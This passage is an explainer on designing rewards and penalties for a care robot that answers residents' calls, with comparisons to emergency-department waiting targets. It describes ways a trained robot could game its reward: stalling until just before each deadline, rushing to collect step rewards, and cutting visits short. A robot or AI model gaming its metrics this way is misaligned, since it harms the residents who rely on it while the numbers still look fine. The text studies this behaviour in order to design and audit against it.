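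It is unclear whether the reward for spare time made the robot hurry. To make the problem learnable, Wang and colleagues also rewarded the robot for every step at which it met the requirement, so it received more reward by arriving earlier. That alone might explain the hurry, and they did not train a robot without the reward for spare time to compare. In a harder task, where the robot had to keep visiting two loading stations, it left each one as soon as it had finished. A care robot with several residents to visit might cut its visits short in the same way.

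The next table applies three repairs to the same four arrivals:

| Arrival after | 10 s | 59 s | 61 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-second deadline, minus 0.002 for each second waited | 0.98 | 0.88 | −0.12 | −1.2 |
| Share of three limits met (60, 120 and 300 s) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cap of 300 s, with the squared wait in minutes as a cost | kept, 0.03 | kept, 0.97 | kept, 1.03 | broken, 100 |

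The penalty of 0.002 points per second gives the robot a reason to set off before it dusts the shelf, unless 19 seconds of dusting is worth more than 0.038 points. The penalty continues after the deadline, so a late robot still has a reason to come. But the score also drops by a whole point at 60 seconds, as much as the robot would lose by waiting another 500 seconds, so it would still take risks to arrive just before the deadline.

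Setting several limits with increasingly serious consequences replaces one large jump in the penalty with smaller ones. Missing a 60-second limit might only add a line to the log, missing a 120-second limit might alert a nurse, and missing a 300-second limit might count as an incident that the home must investigate. A robot that has missed the first limit still has a reason to meet the next. Staff can also explain and audit each limit separately. But the robot can still delay until just before each limit without penalty. After 300 seconds it again has no reason to hurry, so the last limit needs to trigger a duty that continues, such as fetching a human.

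England has considered a different way to soften its target. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, a 2019 review proposed four new standards for emergency departments, including the mean waiting time. A mean counts every minute equally, whether it is a patient's tenth or three-hundredth. This removes both the slack before the deadline and the cliff at it, but many short waits can mask one very long one, and the mean gives no basis for choosing between Ada and Ben.

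The repair that does best on these tests combines a safety cap with a graded preference. The robot must arrive within 300 seconds, and among the plans that achieve this it chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. Unlike the earlier repair, which combined a cap with a duty to set off when able, this one lets the robot compare plans. A squared penalty rises slowly at first. Cutting a wait from 10 seconds to 5 saves only 0.02, which hardly justifies a collision in the corridor, while cutting one from 125 seconds to 120 saves 0.34. The penalty has to keep rising after the cap, because otherwise a robot that has already missed 300 seconds would have no reason to hurry.

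Squaring the waiting times still doesn't account for why someone called. Suppose one resident has been waiting 200 seconds for a newspaper when another falls, and every trip again takes 40 seconds. The robot can help either resident first and keep both waits within the cap. Going to the newspaper reader first gives the lower total cost unless the designer weights a fall more than about 4.3 times as heavily as a newspaper request. So the home still has to choose weights as well as a cap, and a shorter cap for falls would also be sensible.

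A home can check for distortion later by plotting the robot's arrival times. A cluster just below 300 seconds would be a warning. As with the hospitals, though, the robot could have either rushed to residents it would otherwise have reached too late or put off residents it could have reached sooner. The home can tell which happened from the robot's log, which, unlike the hospital records, also shows when the robot set off and what it was doing before.
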